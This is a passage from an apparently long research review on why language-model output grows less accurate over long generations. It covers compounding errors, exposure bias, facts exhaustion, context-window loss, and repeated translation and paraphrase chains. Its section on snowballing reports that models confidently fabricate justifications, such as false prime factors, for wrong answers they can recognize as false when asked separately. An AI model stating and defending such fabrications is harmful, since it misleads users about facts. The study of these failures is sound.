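| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
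| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last fifth of Llama's output was its worst, or tied for worst, at every article length. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed the same tendency, and Llama also did worse toward the end on scientific papers and government reports. Mistral's last fifth, by contrast, was at least as well supported as the average of its first four at six of the eight article lengths, though it was the worst for articles of 5,000 and 8,000 tokens.

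The order of facts in a summary doesn't fully explain the decline in accuracy, even if summaries put the clearest facts first and the harder ones last. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with ones that people had written. Accuracy dipped in the middle of the human summaries and then recovered, while in Llama's it kept falling.

Errors also become more common later in image captions. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text as input. Of the objects mentioned in a caption's first claim, 4.1% were not in the image. The share rose to 6.8% in the second claim, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onward.

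*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina et al., 2026) found no systematic rise in hallucination toward the end of answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although other studies find that accuracy declines. Its plots cover only answers of up to 12 claims, and there were too few longer ones to compare reliably. The shortness of the answers alone may not explain the disagreement, since many of Llama 2 70B's biographies drifted within the first five claims. It may also be that an instruction-tuned model often ends a short answer before it has to guess, whereas a base model prompted with the start of an encyclopedia article tends to keep writing.

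### Attention as a possible cause

Yang and colleagues suggest that the decline in summaries comes from attention, which is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. As a summary grows, the model could give more weight to its own text and less to the source. They found that Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about the same. In most of the models other than Mistral, attention also became more concentrated on generated text as the output grew.

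This fits Mistral's different results, but it is only a correlation across a few models. The researchers didn't test whether changing a model's attention to the summary would change its errors. A test of methods for reducing the decline gives some indirect support. When Llama summarized an article in chunks and then merged the results, which kept each partial summary short, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75. AdaCAD, a decoding method meant to keep the output closer to the source, raised the average score for the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64.

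The explanation also can't apply unchanged to a base model writing from a short prompt, because the model has no source document to neglect and, after a few sentences, its input is nearly all its own text. Its later errors may instead occur because it runs out of well-known facts or because early errors lead to more, though *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that making the first sentence of a biography false barely changed the precision of the rest.

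## Whether one false statement causes the next

A false statement stays in a base model's input until it drops out of the context window, so it could lead the model to write more false statements. If this is why later claims are less accurate, a program that removed the first few errors as they appeared would also prevent many later ones. Removing early errors would not have this effect if accuracy falls because the model is running out of relevant facts from its training data.

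### The compounding argument

In a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized a simple argument that errors must compound in autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. Suppose each claim in a text has a 1% chance of being false. The chance that 100 claims are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is 63%. With 1,000 claims, the chance of at least one error is over 99.99%.

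This explains why a long text is rarely free of errors, but not why later claims are less accurate than earlier ones. The calculation uses a constant error rate, so factual precision is 99% throughout, and the last ten claims contain 0.1 errors on average, just like the first ten.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two assumptions behind the argument. The first is that the chance of an error is constant and independent of earlier errors. If errors always came in pairs, at the same average rate, the chance of at least one error in 100 claims would be only about 39%. The second is that the model never recovers, so a single error ruins the whole task. This fits a long calculation, where one wrong number spoils the final answer, but not a biography, most of which can be true even if the birth date is wrong.

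The same arithmetic shows how much small improvements matter. If p is the accuracy of each step and s is the required chance of finishing without an error, the longest possible task has about

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, n is 69 at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

Precision would fall over the course of a text if the effect of each error were permanent. If each claim had a 1% chance of being false until the first error, and every claim after that error were false, the hundredth claim would be false 63% of the time. The decline in precision therefore depends on how much an error raises the chance of another and how soon that effect wears off.

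### Exposure bias and recovery

Exposure bias is one way errors could accumulate. The model is trained to predict the next token in human text, but during long generation it is mostly continuing text it wrote itself. One odd token may make the next prediction worse, which takes the text even further from the training data.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analyzed the problem with a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. A car trained only on good driving, for example, has no examples of how to get back onto the road. If ε is the model's average error per token on human text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies within these limits:

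T × ε ≤ total error ≤ T² × ε

The total error is at its lower limit when the model does as well on its own text as on human text, and at its upper limit when errors accumulate as fast as possible. The excess error is the percentage by which the total exceeds the lower limit.

Arora and colleagues measured this in the smallest GPT-2, a base model. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and generated texts of up to 512 tokens. "Error" here is the difference between the model's probabilities and those of a reference model, a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. Excess error grew almost in proportion to length, so total error grew faster than length. It also depended on the sampling rule:

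| Rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.7% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 90% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 22% |
| Pure sampling (T = 1) | 39.4% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 16% |

These figures are evidence that errors accumulate, but only slightly. The highest excess in the table is about 70%, while the upper limit for a 512-token text is 51,100%.

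Excess error also doesn't measure whether text is false. One prompt described an attempt to break through the Union blockade of Savannah during the American Civil War. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 kept repeating that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on December 23. At temperature 1.2, the setting with the least excess error, it wrote about General Grant's arrest at the nonexistent "Battle of Camp Amish". Higher temperatures reduced repetition here, but Lee and colleagues found that more randomness makes text less accurate.

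He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had a more reassuring result: their model wrote almost as well after its own text as after human text. They reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should continue a human-written passage much better than one of its own. They trained a small base model on Wikipedia, had it continue passages of both kinds, 20 to 60 tokens long, and scored the next 20 tokens by how closely their wording resembled real articles. The scores were at most about 1% better after human text, and the gap didn't grow with passage length. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations of 60-token passages an average of 3.61 for quality when the passage was human-written and 3.59 when it was the model's own.

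He and colleagues then damaged the human passages. Shuffling the words lowered the score by 6% to 10%, and replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered it by about 10%. But the longer the model continued after a shuffled passage, the closer its text came to normal quality, an effect the researchers call self-recovery.

Only the wording is known to have recovered, because nobody checked the facts. In one test, the model continued its own passage about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. In the continuation, he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. Sentences like these can still score well on fluency.

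The two studies partly disagree because they measured different things over different lengths. He and colleagues tested passages of up to about 100 tokens, too short to reveal slow drift. Braverman and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found uncertainty kept rising over several hundred tokens or more. Arora and colleagues' measure also has no upper limit for a single token, so a few extreme disagreements with the reference model can make up much of the total. A model that recovers its fluency can still go on inventing facts.

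### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for false statements that a model makes only because of an earlier one. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator from a given state attend a given college? The answer was always no.
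- Given a list of 12 flights, can you get from one city to another? The answer was again always no.

These questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4, both instruction-tuned, began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before generating any of those steps. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and both followed every wrong answer with a justification.

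GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.) When Zhang and colleagues asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. They call a false claim a snowballed hallucination if the model rejects it when asked separately. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

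The averages combine very different results. In an extended version of the paper, published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognized 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. The flight list is in the prompt, so ChatGPT can check a flight just by reading, but it needs arithmetic to check a factor. The correct answer to every question about a false factor is "no", so a general tendency to say no would also count as recognition.

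Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference. Beam search, which could be tested only on Llama 2 70B Chat, left its average error rate unchanged at 67%. Asking the models to think step by step worked much better, because the reasoning then came before the answer. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. But when each question combined three smaller ones, even with this instruction both models were wrong more than half the time.

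The experiment shows that a model can state something false even though it can give the right answer when asked separately. But its questions make a false explanation almost unavoidable after a wrong answer, because there is no true explanation of why a prime number isn't prime. A biography with the wrong birth date, by contrast, can continue with true statements about the person's career. Zhang and colleagues expect snowballing in open-ended text too, but they didn't test it there.

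They also suggest a cause that applies to base models. People revise their drafts before publishing them, so training text contains few examples of an author making a mistake and then retracting it. They did see GPT-4 admit and correct a mistake in a few cases.

### A history of wrong answers

Other experiments put many errors into the context instead of one. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether a model that has given wrong answers will give more of them. It used gpt-3.5-turbo, the instruction-tuned model behind ChatGPT, which had to complete simple statements by choosing between two words, such as "red" or "blue" for the color of apples. Before each question, the prompt showed up to ten earlier questions, all answered wrongly. The author ran each of ten versions of the instructions 100 times for every number of earlier answers.

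With seven of the ten versions of the prompt, the model made almost no errors after one or two wrong answers. Its error rate passed 10% only after three or more wrong answers, then rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional one, to more than 60% after ten. In two other versions, the instruction was to be as accurate as before, or to choose between always being right and always being wrong. With these, the model was wrong about 90% of the time after two to four wrong answers. In the last version, the instruction was to answer incorrectly, and the model did so from the start.

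The author had first reported that earlier wrong answers hardly mattered, but withdrew that result after finding a bug. *I was wrong simulator theory is real*, by the same author, explains that the program had labeled the earlier answers as system messages, which normally carry the developer's instructions, instead of as the model's own replies. With the correct labels, the effect appeared. This suggests that a chat model responds differently to errors marked as its own. A base model's input has no such labels, and a commenter pointed out that the study should also have tested a base model.

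Ten consecutive wrong answers to easy questions are also a clear pattern, and continuing it is arguably the right response. In this study the model never continued from its own answers, so the results don't show whether it would start a run of wrong answers by itself.

Sinha and colleagues tested a more natural mixture of right and wrong answers. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They scored each turn only on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

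Accuracy still fell as the turns went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with their own, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so context length caused some of the decline. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. All of these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

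They suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A record full of mistakes is likely to contain more, so a model that predicts likely continuations should produce more, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. Models that write out long reasoning before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than to continue the text, or because they worked out each answer without relying on earlier ones. A base model has had no reinforcement learning, so it should be more vulnerable.

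### Running out of facts

Results for biographies are quite different. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested three explanations for why accuracy declines with length, using GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model. The researchers requested biographies of 183 people at five lengths and checked each atomic claim against Wikipedia and, if necessary, a web search. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. It declined less in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

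If errors spread from one claim to the next, false claims should cluster together. In a first test of this, the correlation between the accuracy of adjacent claims was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart.

They also made the opening sentence of each biography false and let GPT-4o continue. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of each part was:

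| Opening sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Made false | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The second sentence became half a percentage point less accurate, and the rest of the biography became slightly more accurate. This is direct evidence that one wrong detail does not always make the text after it less accurate. But few later claims depend on an actor's exact birth date. Changing Ford's profession would have been a harder test, since claims about his films, awards and colleagues all depend on it.

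The researchers next tested whether a longer context makes a model less accurate, regardless of its content. GPT-4o wrote a section about a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section about their career, and the researchers checked only the career section. Its precision went from 92.5% to 92.3% when the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.5% to 92.8% when the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words. The longer first sections presumably contained more false claims, so this is further evidence that earlier errors didn't cause later ones.

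The remaining explanation is facts exhaustion, in which a model states its well-known facts first and moves on to less certain ones as the text grows. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two. Both versions were the same length, but the second required fewer facts about each topic. To make the comparison fair, they combined answers so that each topic contributed the same number of words to both sides. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair they tried:

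| Topics | 400 words on one topic | 200 words on each of two |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote a 100-word and a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The shorter one correctly dated his time as chief justice of a state high court from 2010, but the longer one said he was promoted to the post in 2009. Since the model got the year right in the shorter text, the error looks more like unreliable recall than a missing fact.

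The differences are consistent but small, at 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Some of the gap may also come from the fact-checking, because obscure details are less likely to appear on Wikipedia or in search results. A checker may therefore reject more of the true claims that a model makes after it has stated the well-known facts. The researchers inferred facts exhaustion from GPT-4o's output because they couldn't observe which facts GPT-4o had learned.

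### Evidence that false claims cluster

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing does matter in long factual answers and is worse in larger models. The study covers Qwen3 models and instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, all without a separate reasoning stage. The models wrote biographies and other factual descriptions on request, and another model checked each claim by searching the web.

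In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one (about 80% versus 74%). In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely (50% versus 29%), and the gap was also larger in percentage points.

This seems to contradict the weak correlation in GPT-4o's biographies, but the two results are closer than they look. If q is the overall error rate and r is the correlation between neighboring claims, then

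chance of an error after an error = q + r × (1 − q)

chance of an error after a true claim = q × (1 − r)

With an error rate of 9% and a correlation of 0.1, roughly the values for GPT-4o, the chance of an error is 18% after another error and 8% after a correct statement. That makes an error 2.2 times as likely after another error, a higher ratio than Chakrabarti found. When errors are rare, the ratio can be large even if the correlation is small.

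Clustering also doesn't show that one error caused the next. Some parts of a person's life are harder for a model to recall than others, so errors about an obscure childhood will cluster even if none influences another. Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but some claims within an answer may still be harder to recall than others.

Even if the whole effect were causal, it would stop raising the error rate after a few claims. If each claim depended only on the one before it and the first were true, the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model would give an error rate of 29% for the second claim, 35% for the third and 36% for the fourth, levelling off just below 37%. That is a rise of about a quarter. In the table below, the same model's error rate almost doubles over the whole answer, so something else, such as facts exhaustion, would have to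 explain most of the increase.

The table covers Chakrabarti's tests on LongFact++, a set of requests for long factual answers. The last column comes from multiplying the two before it, so it is only approximate:

| Qwen3 parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative increase by the end | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 19 |
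| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 17 |

Chakrabarti's claim that larger models decline faster is based on the relative increase in errors, which is large partly because those models start with few errors. In percentage points, the increase peaks at 4 billion parameters. The largest model was still the most accurate overall, with 75% of its claims supported.

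Chakrabarti also tried to show causation by changing the text as the model wrote it. A larger model from the same family scored each possible next token x, and the program calculated how far the two models disagreed:

δ(x) = log P_model(x) − log P_larger(x)

Where the average disagreement was large, the program lowered the probability of tokens whose disagreement was far from that average, while keeping the average fixed. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Applying this change only between two consecutive unsupported claims prevented the second claim in 21% to 60% of cases.

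These effects are large, but the program used a larger model with more knowledge to choose which tokens to suppress. It may therefore have prevented errors by supplying knowledge, rather than by stopping one error from causing another. Keeping the average disagreement fixed doesn't exclude this, because the suppressed tokens include those to which the smaller model assigns much higher probability than the larger one does. A better test of causation would replace a false claim with a true one without intervening in the model's later predictions. The GPT-4o study was close to this test in reverse.

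### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A false answer to one of Zhang and colleagues' questions requires a false justification. In the running totals and the two-word questions, the earlier errors share a type and a format, so they form a pattern the model can continue. A biography has neither feature. Each claim is about something different, and a model that knows the title of an actor's best-known film can usually state it even if it got the birth date wrong.

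We therefore expect errors to spread in long text when later statements depend on them. A model that gives a person the wrong profession, for example, has to invent a career to match. The same happens when a list or a plot builds on an invented item. A wrong date that nothing else refers to should cause few further errors.

The type of model probably matters too, but none of these studies falsified a sentence in a biography written by a base model and then checked the rest, which would be the most useful test. Arora and colleagues and He and colleagues used base models but didn't check facts, while the studies that counted wrong answers or false claims used models with further training. The effect may be larger in base models, because they aren't trained to correct themselves and a mistake can even make them change genre. Lee and colleagues also found that false prompts made base models'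 output less accurate.

Base models can recover after a false statement. Llama 3 8B, for example, invented a role in its biography of Elsa Pataky and then returned to correct claims. For a GPT-3-class model writing freely, the most likely explanation is that running out of facts causes most of the steady decline in accuracy, and that some errors produce short runs of related ones. The evidence that running out of facts causes the decline comes mainly from a single instruction-tuned model, so the cause may be different in a base model.

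### Rejecting false segments during generation

If errors do spread, removing each one before the model continues could stop them. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method called SHARS that generates text one segment at a time and runs a hallucination detector on each segment. If the detector flags a segment, SHARS discards it and samples another, so the model continues only from text that has passed the check. The paper's detector measures the model's own uncertainty about the meaning of a segment and needs no outside source, though the method would also work with a web search.

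The paper reports that SHARS substantially reduces hallucination in long texts while keeping them at least as informative. Unlike the early stopping that Spataru and colleagues tested, SHARS lets the text continue past a bad segment. This would be especially useful for a base model, which rarely corrects a sentence it has produced.

The method would reduce the share of false segments even if errors never spread, though the paper presents it as a cure for snowballing. Suppose that 20% of segments are false, each independently, and that the detector catches half of the false ones and never rejects a true one. Of every 100 segments generated, the program keeps 80 true and 10 false, so the share of false segments falls from 20% to 11%. To show that the method also stops errors from spreading, an experiment would have to let some false segments through at random and compare the accuracy of what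 follows when they are kept and when they are removed.

Resampling also can't supply a fact that the model lacks. If the model has no more facts about a person, it will either keep producing segments that the detector rejects or move on to a topic it has more facts about. A detector based on uncertainty will accept a falsehood that the model produces with confidence every time.

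## What happens when output is fed back repeatedly

A program can feed a model's output back to it by extending the text in chunks or by rewriting it repeatedly. When the program extends the text, the opening stays in the model's input until the text outgrows the context window, but when it rewrites the text, the original is gone after one round.

Neither procedure changes the model's parameters, so a fresh run from the original prompt starts without the accumulated errors. In model collapse, by contrast, developers train new models on text that earlier models generated, and rarer kinds of content gradually disappear from the new models' output.

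### How the opening leaves the window

Suppose a story has a 500-token opening and a program uses GPT-3 to extend the story 256 tokens at a time. The input can be at most 1,792 tokens long, because the 2,048-token window must also hold the new tokens.

| Call | Length of text before the call | Oldest tokens dropped | Tokens in the input | Length of text after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 756 |
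| 6 | 1,780 | 0 | 1,780 | 2,036 |
| 7 | 2,036 | 244 | 1,792 | 2,292 |
| 8 | 2,292 | 500 | 1,792 | 2,548 |
| 9 | 2,548 | 756 | 1,792 | 2,804 |

From the eighth call on, the input contains none of the opening, although the story is only about 1,700 words long. On the ninth call, the first chunk GPT-3 wrote is gone too.

Suppose that in the opening of a story, the heroine's brother Tom drowned as a boy, and the later text mentions him only by name. By the eighth call, the opening is no longer in the input, so a scene in which Tom arrives for dinner is consistent with everything that is. GPT-3 may give the scene a high probability, in which case a program that checks for uncertainty would not flag it. Finding the contradiction requires the whole text.

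A program can protect important facts by putting a summary at the top of every input. A 300-token summary would leave 1,492 tokens for recent text. But if the model also updates the summary as the story grows, each rewrite can lose facts.

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes describes a related fault, where a model writes as if its input contained text that isn't there. In her example, the prompt introduces a blog post about language models but includes only the title, then asks what the post covers about the history of the field. The model summarizes the missing post. Barnes thinks this happens partly because many training documents have gaps, for instance where the text was in an image. A story without its opening resembles such a document, so when a character refers to an earlier scene, we would expect the model to invent that scene.

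### Janus's account of drift

The Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes why GPT-3's stories turn strange, as explained by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who experimented extensively with the model. A base model's predictions depend on what kind of document the text appears to be. If a character in a Victorian story takes out a cell phone, the text no longer looks like ordinary historical fiction. A human author who wrote that scene probably meant it as part of a dream or a simulation, so GPT-3 continues the story as one. The characters begin to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and whether it is real.

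Bayes' rule describes this kind of inference:

P(kind of document | text) ∝ P(kind of document) × P(text | kind of document)

Suppose that, before the phone appears, there is a 1% chance that the story is about a dream or a simulation, and that a phone turns up in one in 100 such stories but only one in 100,000 ordinary Victorian ones. With these invented numbers, the phone raises the chance of a dream or simulation from 1% to 91%. GPT-3 need not do this calculation explicitly, but a model that predicts human text well has to behave roughly as if it did. Each dreamlike passage the model writes is then further evidence for the same reading, so one slip can change the rest of the story.

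The story is fiction, so the phone isn't a hallucination. The same reasoning could apply to factual writing, though. An absurd date might make an encyclopedia article look like a parody, and parodies contain more false statements.

Janus also noticed that after repeating a sentence many times, GPT-3 sometimes leaves the loop by remarking that the text is an example of a language model's output. Its training data included discussions of its predecessor, GPT-2, with samples in which GPT-2 repeated itself endlessly. In one sample, GPT-3 wrote "and" on six lines in a row and then introduced an essay on how to use GPT-2.

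### Loom and the effect of choosing branches

Janus wrote many of these stories with Loom, a program they built for working with GPT-3. Loom shows a story as a branching tree. At any point, it can generate several continuations, and a person chooses which one to follow.

Drift can be hidden when a person chooses among several versions of each passage. Suppose each new passage has a 30% chance of containing a contradiction. Without selection, the chance that 20 passages contain no contradictions is below 0.1%. If a person sees five versions of each passage and always picks a consistent one when there is one, the chance rises to 95%. The model is no more reliable, but its errors are in the discarded versions.

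A person can also steer a story toward strangeness by choosing among continuations. If a character questions reality in one continuation out of 20, someone looking for this has a 40% chance of finding it among ten branches. The main example in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* is a chapter in the style of a Harry Potter fan fiction, in which a professor explains magical books that contain many possible stories. The post calls it a "rigged demo". Janus spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favorite result, and the post quotes only the best parts.

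Loom is more useful with a base model because the model's samples vary more. According to the same post, InstructGPT almost always answered 63 to one request for a random number, while the older version gave different answers.

### Objections to the simulator view

Janus later developed this account in the essay *Simulators*, which compares a base model to a program that simulates the processes behind its text. Barnes objects that a long simulation won't stay accurate unless someone intervenes. She expects accumulated errors to push the text out of the training distribution fairly quickly. She prefers to think of the model as predicting which token would come next in its training data.

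Janus and Barnes agree that a mistake changes what follows. Janus's account is more informative while the odd text still resembles something people write, such as a story about a dream. Barnes's objection matters more once the text resembles nothing in the training data, because the model then has little basis for continuing it. Braverman et al. and Cao et al. measured rising uncertainty, which supports her objection, although they didn't test whether the text was true.

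*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* adds that a system can predict text very well and still generate it very badly, as in Braverman and colleagues' example of a model with a small chance of switching to random words.

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* uses hallucination as evidence against the view that language models are literally simulators. Its examples are reviews of nonexistent films, written in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. An accurate simulation of such a character should admit that it hasn't heard of the film. Next-token prediction explains the reviews better, since people who write film reviews have usually seen the film.

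All of this evidence is observational. Janus's examples come from long use of GPT-3, often with a person choosing the branches, and the blog post gives no figures for how often a mistake leads to a dream or a simulation. A controlled test would add an anachronism to half of a set of stories, generate many continuations without selection, and count how often the characters question their world.

### Repeated translation and paraphrase

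Researchers have studied repeated rewriting more systematically, mostly with instruction-tuned models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is modeled on the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. An instruction-tuned model translated each of 450 English texts into another language and back, then did the same with the result, for 100 rounds. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts.

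Llama 3.1 8B Instruct repeatedly translated a news article into Thai and back. The original article was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After two rounds, the story was nearly intact. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock had come loose from it. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and the story included an explosion. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car. The number 50,000 remained throughout, but its currency and meaning had changed.

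Mohamed and colleagues measured these changes with FActScore, using the original text as the source instead of Wikipedia and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Because the score covers only claims in the new version, it penalizes invented and altered claims more directly than missing ones. For news articles, the average change in the score per round was:

| Intermediate language | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
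|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These averages can't apply to every one of the 100 rounds, because a loss of 0.038 per round would total 3.8 and the score can fall by at most 1. They are more useful for comparing languages and models than for predicting the score after a given number of rounds.

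Mistral lost facts slightly faster through Vietnamese than through Chinese, even though Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, which Mohamed and colleagues associate with the slower losses. This result fits better with their other suggestion, that the models had seen too little of some languages in training.

Picking Llama or Mistral at random for each translation didn't prevent the loss. The loss through French was about the same as with Mistral alone, and the loss through Thai was −0.035, much closer to Mistral's result than to Llama's.

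The score declined fastest when each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. It fell to 0.054 after ten rounds, an average loss of about a quarter of its remaining value per round. It then leveled off, reaching 0.04 after 100 rounds, because there was almost nothing left to lose. Chains with only French and Thai also ended at 0.04 but had slightly higher scores after ten rounds. Part of that difference may come from their having three translations per round instead of five.

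Rewriting within one language also distorted the text. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 9B paraphrased 30 news articles for 100 rounds, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The wording changed quickly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and hadn't clearly leveled off by the end. Llama preserved the facts best, and a chain mixing all three models lost them fastest.

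### Temperature, prompts and stable texts

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on temperature. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 articles into French and back at five temperatures from almost zero to 1. Near zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, accuracy fell fastest and kept falling.

A near-zero temperature makes translation almost deterministic. If one round turns a text back into exactly the same text, every later round will too, so errors stop accumulating. At a higher temperature, the model may choose a different word in each round, and the next round can't correct the change because it doesn't have access to the original. Mohamed and colleagues' low-temperature result shows that distortion doesn't have to keep growing, although they call it unavoidable.

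More restrictive prompts also helped. The model preserved facts best with the strictest of three translation prompts, which told it not to add, omit or change any detail. This depends on the model following instructions, so it may not work as well for a base model.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) examined what texts become after language models process them repeatedly. They tested six instruction-tuned models on three tasks: rephrasing a text, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it. Each chain had 50 steps, and at each step the model received only the most recent text. For every model and task, they ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, which included scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments.

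One chain started with an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the writer was still complaining about the mockery, but the quotations and the mention of Danang airbase were gone. In the final version, the writer also announced the end of their friendship, despite having denied in the original that they were friends. The chain of continuations ended with a eulogy promising that a dear friend would never be forgotten.

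The continuation task resembles chunked continuation with a very short window. Each piece can follow sensibly from the one before it, even when the last is unrelated to the first. Some of Mistral's continuations degenerated into long strings of hashtags, which Perez and colleagues removed before their main analysis.

They measured toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty, which they estimated from sentence length and the share of long words. To see whether these properties settled, they fitted a line relating each property's value in the final text to its value in the starting text:

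final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1 and another 50 rounds would have the same effect, the values approach

I / (1 − s)

Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor. Suppose a difficulty score estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. If I is 9 and s is 0.25, the attractor is 12, and a text that starts at 20 would reach 14 after 50 rounds and 12.5 after 100. The closer s is to zero, the less the starting text matters and the stronger the attractor.

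They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. Attractors were strongest for continuation and weakest for rephrasing, so the starting text mattered less when the task was more open. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and inspiration but not for continuation, perhaps because continuation already allowed so much freedom.

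Texts can vary widely even when the attractor is strong, because s is close to zero whenever a model forgets the starting text, however varied its results are. In both Llama models, positivity split into two groups, so an attractor calculated from a single line could fall between them, where there are few texts.

### The test on base models

Perez and colleagues also ran the chains with the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which allows a controlled comparison with the instruction-tuned versions. The base models had attractors too. Their texts tended toward greater length and lower difficulty than those of the instruction-tuned versions, while toxicity and positivity settled at similar values. The attractor for toxicity was weaker in the base models, and the one for difficulty was stronger.

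Some of these differences may arise because the tasks were instructions, and a base model asked to rephrase a text may continue the request instead of carrying it out. More importantly, none of the four properties measures truth, so the experiment shows that repeated generation shifts the style of a base model's text but doesn't show how quickly the model loses or invents facts. Mohamed and colleagues measured factual accuracy, but not in base models.

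### Chains that keep the earlier answers

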